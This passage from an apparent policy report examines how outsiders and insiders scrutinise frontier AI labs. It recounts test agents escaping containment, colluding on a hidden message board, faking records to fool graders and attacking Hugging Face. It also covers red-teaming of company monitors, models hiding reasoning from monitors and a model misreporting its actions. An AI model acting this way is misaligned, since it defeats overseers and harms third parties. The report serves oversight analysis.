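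The institute's results for GPT-5.5 were similar. It completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI had rated the model High but not Critical because it couldn't independently produce complete attacks on well-protected real systems. The institute's results don't contradict that assessment, because the practice network was undefended.

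### Audit cards

Readers need to know the conditions of a test to judge its result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way to report them. An audit card would describe the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It would also give their assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limits of their findings. Because a new version of a model can appear within a month, the card would state which changes to the model would make the results obsolete. The card could be a section of an existing report, with confidential details removed.

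The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only 3 reports described the evaluators' backgrounds.

The individual scores are more surprising, because all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research or the UK institute got 0 for selection and payment. Only three reports, on models from Google and Cohere, got any credit. The scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so the seven may well have been the better evaluations. But outside evaluators are valuable largely because they are independent, and these reports gave readers little information for judging that independence. METR's account of its access and contract for GPT-5.6 Sol is much closer to what Staufer and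 colleagues wanted.

### Researchers without an invitation

All these evaluators depend on companies to give them access. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argued that many more people should be able to test AI systems after release. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, was presenting the work of a group from universities, the security field, industry and civil society. He praised the companies' internal teams but thought the task was too large for them. The group estimated that about a billion people used these systems, in dozens of languages, and that a company's testing team probably had no fluent speakers of some of those languages. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and hackers could find flaws that the company's staff would miss.

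People who find ordinary software flaws often have a safe harbour, a promise that the company won't take legal action against good-faith research. They also have established ways to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Longpre said Google alone had paid out $12 million in the previous year. For most other flaws in AI systems, he found no such legal protection, and reporting and reward schemes were only beginning to appear. People who found such a flaw tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media.

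Longpre proposed safe harbours for AI researchers, rewards for reporting flaws, and a standard form for the reports. Each report would go to every company affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. These measures would greatly increase the number of independent testers, but companies would have to find a way to tell researchers from attackers, who may send the same prompts. They also can't replace testing before release, because the public would already have the flawed model and the researchers would see only the version with safeguards.

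### Why companies limit access

Companies have some good reasons not to give outsiders full access. Stein-Perlman acknowledged on AI Lab Watch that early access increases the risk of leaks about products, release dates and misbehaving models. A model without safeguards can also do damage during testing. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, in versions not sold to the public.

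On 1 October, the AI Security Institute described the security changes it had since made and the work that remained. But the companies' own tests have gone wrong in the same way, most seriously in the break-in at Hugging Face. The danger is therefore a better reason to secure test facilities than to keep outsiders away.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November 2026 report on the speed of the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to redact the same details, so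 outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

Testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. Anthropic said its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support". Stein-Perlman didn't see why it should be hard to share a model through an API, with or without its safeguards. That seems right for simple access, but evaluators who need help with unfamiliar tools or internal data will take more of a company's time.

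If a company releases a model without waiting for outside test results, the public may learn of a problem only after it has the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than OpenAI's previous models. In 2024, Stein-Perlman suggested that companies could be bound not to release a model until it passed an external test, but he doubted that this would happen without regulation.

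## Reviews and investigations inside the company

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised an internal survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," the company wrote. But one of the sixteen participants had never directly answered the question. Testing the model could not have revealed this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR learned it from details of the responses that Anthropic shared.

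Unlike testers, outsiders who can read internal records and question staff can find out whether a safeguard that a company describes exists and works, and can compare a published claim with the evidence behind it, including evidence the company left out. But the company still decides which records they see, which questions they may investigate and, often, what they may publish.

### Sixteen answers

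A survey of employees was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The model did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule this out. Anthropic therefore asked employees how likely it was that the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, and five people did not initially choose it. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't directly answered.

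The missing answer probably made little difference to the risk. METR had more serious objections to the survey. The lowest answer option covered any chance from 0 to just under 50%, so if all sixteen employees had believed the chance was 40%, the result would have been just as reassuring. The survey began by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the danger level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

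These problems are easy to fix. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to track firmer evidence, such as spending on AI research and improvements in algorithms.

METR could have made its other main objection without inside access. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

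METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence.

That is a reasonable way to reach the right answer in May, but it would not have helped anyone decide in February whether to release the model. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

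### Two versions of the same review

METR published two versions of this review. In the original, it counted the misreported survey answer as a significant problem (METR, 2026). In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence and reported no issues with how the company had presented its evidence. METR did much the same for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the updated reviews, readers would have thought Anthropic's summaries were sound from the start.

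In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models at the time was "very low but not negligible." Sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as undermining safety research. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions. A reviewer with both can tell whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.

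To review Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review of the section on automated research, but didn't. It could also have vetoed publication. However, it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would probably have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Redactions alone can still remove a lot, as when Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November 2026 report on the speed of its research.

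In all these reviews, METR started from an argument that Anthropic had written. METR distinguishes this from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case, because people reviewing someone else's argument can easily miss a danger it leaves out. Companies sometimes disclose problems voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from Anthropic's August 2026 report, including a case in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. But readers can't tell from such a list whether it is complete.

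### Attacking the safeguards from inside

METR made its own risk assessment in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, after studying four companies' internal models and non-public information such as how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

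Whether such a deployment would last depends largely on the company's monitoring. A company can truthfully write that it monitors its agents even if the monitor misses most of what matters, so the best way to test a monitor is to attack it. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found several vulnerabilities.

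These exercises show that both companies had monitoring systems and that a skilled person could find weaknesses in them within three weeks. They don't show which company's monitoring was better, because the testers attacked different systems and METR tested only part of Anthropic's. OpenAI's test also came more than three months after the failure that made its monitoring widely known.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

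In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, and METR and Redwood published a joint investigation that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

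The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

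| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to the response in July and August | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to their test | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could trick it |
| Warnings the company missed | Several, from late May | Outside the agreed scope |
| How the behaviour arose | Cheating became more common during training | Outside the agreed scope |
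| Whether agents altered records | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors saw | At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked results |
| Whether the new safeguards would work | They would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the task. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring system would check how they had got the answers, so they tried to deceive it. OpenAI also described attempts to mislead the automated graders, but it counted the attack itself as an attempt to find or steal solutions. If the agents only wanted answers, a company could deal with much of the problem by hiding the answers better. Agents that mount an attack to hide their cheating are more worrying, because safety teams rely on the same kinds of records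 to catch misbehaviour.

The disagreement over records is even harder to settle. Both statements in the table could be true if OpenAI's monitors used different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues guessed that a real check for cheating would have used records like the ones they were given. All the faked results they found came from small experiments that agents ran to see whether the trick worked. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't comment on its claim.

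### Warnings only OpenAI could reveal

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation whose agents were probing the company's network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and repaired it, but testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

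OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, and didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It accepts that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

This account is fairly candid. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have left out the advice of 27 June. But outsiders can't tell what else OpenAI's records contain. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and OpenAI (2026) said that a board committee was overseeing the review. But CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, so readers rely on OpenAI to report what the firm confirmed.

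OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring needs the same caution. The company says the system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI designed or adjusted the system after learning what had happened. Staff had also already received a relevant alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alarm, which addresses that failure to act more directly than a better detector would.

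### Six days on the premises

The investigators first agreed to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI first provided about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues objected that the data was incomplete, and on the third visit they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had stopped on schedule, they would have used roughly a fifth of that material and misunderstood part of what happened. Until the third visit, they thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that was organising many of the others.

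They could also check how complete the new material was. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their data included a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. Being able to check this is much better than having to trust OpenAI when it says it has handed over everything important.

METR published a list of what a thorough investigation of this kind would need on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood interviewed staff and got most of the transcripts. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and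 OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The scope of the investigation didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Cutting off access to the model was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations. They thought impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. With access to the model, they could have tested whether it cheated less on similar tasks that were possible.

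### Questions about the agents, not the company

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The parties also agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. Six of them closely resembled questions on METR's list. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

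The added question was fair, and the answer seems to be yes. It meant the investigators could examine the test, but other parts of OpenAI's conduct were off limits. They agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned changes would work. They also couldn't ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which looks like an important exclusion because California's lawsuit alleges many other losses of control.

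OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained over 100. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. The more interesting conflict of interest was its relationship with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit that they were conscious of the need to keep those relationships good, and of the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced their judgment when they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.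 Few evaluators are so open about this pressure, which probably makes the report's tone less reliable than its facts.

The outside report filled a gap in OpenAI's. Forlini noticed that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues couldn't publish them in full either, but they established that OpenAI had clearly told each agent to use only one permitted route, and that agents discussed this limit at length before trying to get round it. This makes it much harder to blame the incident on careless instructions.

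### An investigation by one of the suspects

The amount of material partly limited the investigation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word), far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

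The results were uneven. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 also tended to accept the views of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

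Wijk and colleagues found no cases in which GPT-5.6 lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They checked its work by hand where they could, but it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to accept much of it unchecked. The broad findings are probably reliable because they rest on thousands of messages and many quotations. Explanations of why a particular agent acted as it did are less reliable.

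More time would help with this problem, and so would using a model that had played no part in the attack. More access alone could make it worse by giving investigators more to read.

### Had any scorecard measured the weakness?

OpenAI's test environment had a security flaw that nobody knew about, and someone compiling a scorecard could hardly have found it. Two other weaknesses were easier to foresee. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of the coding agents its staff used more closely than that of models in training and testing, and the people who saw alerts didn't stop the tests.

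None of the scorecards discussed earlier seems to have measured either one. The AI Safety Index came closest, with an indicator for monitoring models that a company uses internally. Its July 2026 grading sheet described OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents in some detail, and OpenAI shared the top grade for existential safety. The description was accurate, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in a part of the company that this monitoring mostly didn't cover. To notice the gap, someone would have had to ask OpenAI which of its agents it wasn't monitoring.

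AI Lab Watch came close in a different way, with a category on whether companies were ready to catch models that scheme during internal use. In July 2025 it gave OpenAI 2% in that category, which was harsh but, with hindsight, fair. No other company scored above 8%, however, so the scores were no basis for predicting that OpenAI would have the first serious accident. The security categories in other scorecards mostly covered outsiders stealing a model, while the danger in July came from models getting out.

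METR had given more specific warnings. In January 2025 it argued that testing just before release is not enough because models can be dangerous earlier. Wijk and colleagues also cite a finding from the Frontier Risk Report that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The July agents did the same when their tasks turned out to be impossible. METR had needed access to internal models to learn about such behaviour, and no scorecard was based on that kind of access.

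### Evaluators who stay

The Hugging Face investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack, whereas an embedded evaluator could in principle be there when the first alert comes in. OpenAI first saw the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with no stake in finishing the tests might have argued on 27 June for stopping them.

Whether an evaluator would have had the chance depends on what they could see. METR's staff at Anthropic have employee-level access and might learn of an alert like that one quickly. The assessors at OpenAI can't read its Slack messages, so they could easily hear about a decision by on-call staff only after the test had finished. Neither arrangement has produced a public account of a similar incident, so it is too early to say how much difference embedding makes.

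Companies also have reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the attempt came before it had staff embedded at Anthropic, when it had much less to protect.

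Embedded evaluators also risk becoming too close to the people they assess. They share an office with them, need their help to understand unfamiliar systems and may one day want to work for them. METR has some protection because it relies on donors, who committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But its admission about the Hugging Face report shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that isn't paying it. A long placement may ease some of that pressure, because the evaluator doesn't need a new invitation after every incident, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

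### From invited reviews to required audits

Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own systems without anyone's permission, and it published its findings on 29 July. But outsiders apparently needed OpenAI's consent to examine its side of the incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They proposed a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and that would work with groups like METR. OpenAI couldn't have stopped such a body from examining its safeguards or its response to the incident.

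An investigation of this kind starts after something has gone wrong. Audits are supposed to find problems earlier, and Congress has considered requiring them. Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Under the proposal, the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security.

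Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less about competent ones who don't want to offend a client. If a company can pick any accredited auditor and pays for the audit itself, each auditor has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors, because a strict one may get no customers.

Several remedies are possible, and they work best together. A public agency could assign auditors to companies, so that auditors couldn't win business by being lenient. Companies could pay into a common fund, so that an auditor's fee wouldn't depend on the result. The agency could also have a second auditor repeat part of the work, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who had missed obvious problems. The main obstacle is that few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI auditing came partly from staff at organisations that already assess models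 for the companies, and a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave very few experienced auditors.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. A company's own safety framework may be too weak. But if auditors instead judge whether the company's models are safe, they will have to make the kind of disputed judgment METR made about Opus 4.6, with no agreed test to settle it.

METR's review suggests a useful way to report such a judgment. It gave Anthropic's main claims separate ratings for how clearly the company had presented the evidence, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. For the claim that the risk from automated research was very low, METR found significant problems in the reasoning but still agreed with the conclusion. A pass-or-fail audit would have recorded a pass and left out those problems.

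Timing is another difficulty. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An auditor who came once a year could easily miss that whole period, and would have needed luck to visit OpenAI between the end of May and the middle of July. Audits on a fixed schedule could check whether a company has good rules for responding to alerts and has followed them in the past, but someone would still have to be watching when the next alert came.

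## Internal safety teams and what employees report

Safety alerts usually go to an AI company's own staff. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That missed the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August, if the limit already covered training runs. OpenAI responded slowly, but the outside groups that grade AI companies would not have known there was a problem.

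An internal safety team can test a model months before the public hears of it, and it has the raw results, including those that were never written up. Its members hear about a launch date in a meeting and can argue with the person who set it. If a result looks odd, they can rerun the test the same afternoon, whereas the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in needed three visits to get most of the transcripts.

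An internal safety team works for the leadership it may need to oppose. Executives set its budget, promote its members and can close it down. Most of what the team knows is also confidential, so an employee who thinks the company's public account is misleading usually can't show anyone why.

GPT-4o, whose missing scorecard Stein-Perlman had noticed from outside, is an example. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing people inside the company, that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The missing scorecard and the rushed tests may or may not be connected, but only insiders could have told the public about the tests.

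### Who can stop a release

Under the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025, employees on the Safety Advisory Group review a model's test results and safeguards and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override its internal safety group. That would achieve less than it seems to if executives could still replace members who said no. A promise to announce each override would be a more modest reform but might do more good. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a record of overrides, so outsiders can't tell how often leadership has used the power, if ever.

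OpenAI's safety rules may also have changed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Researchers would like to use that computing power for other things, so it matters who decides how it is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with safety reviews between the stages. OpenAI therefore makes some of the most important decisions well before anyone proposes a release.

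Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for making sure the company follows its safety framework. Before Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, Kaplan is much harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee, but he also has more to gain from a successful release.

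The Index reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. They recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. Google may have a sensible procedure that it hasn't described, but publishing it would presumably also help an employee who wanted to challenge a release. The reviewers found even less at xAI, which named no decision-maker and had no advisory or oversight body.

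A safety team has to persuade executives to stop a release. Nothing these companies have published shows that the team could stop one against the executives' wishes.

### The model OpenAI kept back

Internal safety teams sometimes succeed in stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company said it had shelved the release because of its internal test results.

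Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. According to Rai's summary of her explanation in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

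The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. This improvement may be related to the model's faults. Training that rewards finishing the job could easily encourage an AI agent that can't open a file to look for another way in when the user wanted it to stop and ask. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that the right balance was still difficult to find, and OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse.

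No scorecard could have included this result, because the model wasn't public. An external evaluator with early access might have noticed the same behaviour but would then have had to convince OpenAI to act on it, which Jain's team was in a much better position to do.

However, outsiders can't check the decision. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out that the original report didn't name them. The public also doesn't know how much worse the model did or what score would have been good enough. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before. GPT-6.1 apparently fell below a standard that GPT-6 had met, but outsiders can't tell whether that standard was strict without the numbers.

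OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It had disclosed the 20 September escape three days earlier, and another misbehaving product would have been very embarrassing. The decision was still right if the tests showed what Jain said they did, but outsiders can't infer from it how the company would have handled a similar result had it not just disclosed an escape.

### Twenty per cent of the computing power

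In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. In May 2024, both said they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

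The pledge was less generous than it sounded, as anyone could see from its wording. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that the team would get 20 units over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units in total, and the team's share would be 0.5%. The real growth rate may have been different, but any fast growth would have made the team's share much smaller than 20% of the total.

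Outsiders couldn't find out how much of this the team received. When Leike left, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he didn't give a figure.

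Leike's testimony is probably accurate on the main point. His complaint was specific, several other people supported it, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing a single number. But he wasn't a neutral witness, since he had lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. His team could also have wanted more computing power than it could use well at that stage.

Both cases happened at the same company, and the team that succeeded had a much easier argument to make. Jain's team could point to a specific model that did badly on certain tests shortly before a launch, while Superalignment was asking for resources to solve a problem that might not become urgent for years. Two cases can't establish a rule, but an internal team probably has the most influence when its concern is about a product with a launch date, because long-term research is easier to postpone.

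### Employees as witnesses

The public learned about the rushed tests and the missing computing power from employees. Their testimony can provide information that no public document does, but it needs the same scrutiny as a system card. Employees who speak out are likely to be more worried or angrier than their colleagues. Those who stay and defend the company depend on it for their salaries and the value of their shares. Because of confidentiality rules, both groups also tend to give their conclusions without the evidence.

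Even an honest employee sees only part of a company. In *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?*, a page that gathers several unrelated forum discussions, Rauno asked why frontier companies leave so much of their safety research unpublished. An OpenAI employee answered that the company published most of its research on extreme risks but didn't do very much of it, and that he had never met resistance to publishing it. Another commenter replied that he had met resistance on several projects at OpenAI. The employee then accepted that he had probably been lucky, since people he trusted had told him of colleagues who were blocked.

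The same employee said he expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the safety research he considered important, because OpenAI valued shipping products more than writing papers. This pressure would not appear in any policy document. It is one person's impression, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, and he was otherwise defending the company.

Outsiders usually learn more from a resignation about the employee's judgment than about specific events. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error". His alternative is in the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Readers can assess much of his argument without trusting him, because it depends mainly on whether a company could recover from its worst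 mistake. His former job lends more weight to what he says about how OpenAI works.

For years, many former employees couldn't speak freely. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company released former employees from the promise. Before then, former employees' silence was not evidence that they were satisfied.

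A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter. A letter with that many signatures is good evidence of how widely staff hold a view, and it is hard to dismiss as the work of a few people with grudges. It is still weak evidence about what a particular model did, because a text that a thousand people will sign usually has to be general, and most of them can't have seen the relevant tests.

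Anonymous disclosures to journalists can be more specific but are harder to check. On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources' main claim was that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* adds that researchers and executives were divided, and that several employees doubted how seriously management took safety.

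Many of the two dozen sources may have heard about the same few tests, so their accounts aren't necessarily independent. Readers also don't know how often the models behaved this way or how many of the sources worked on safety. But the claims fit what OpenAI and METR had already published about GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes them more believable, and the companies didn't flatly deny them. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold a model back even to its own detriment, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, and it's one reason to want outsiders to examine internal models too.

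### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the dismissals involved contact with outsiders, but they agree on little else.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identified the suspected recipient as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had invited Greenblatt that summer to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

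The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on how to keep AI systems monitorable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

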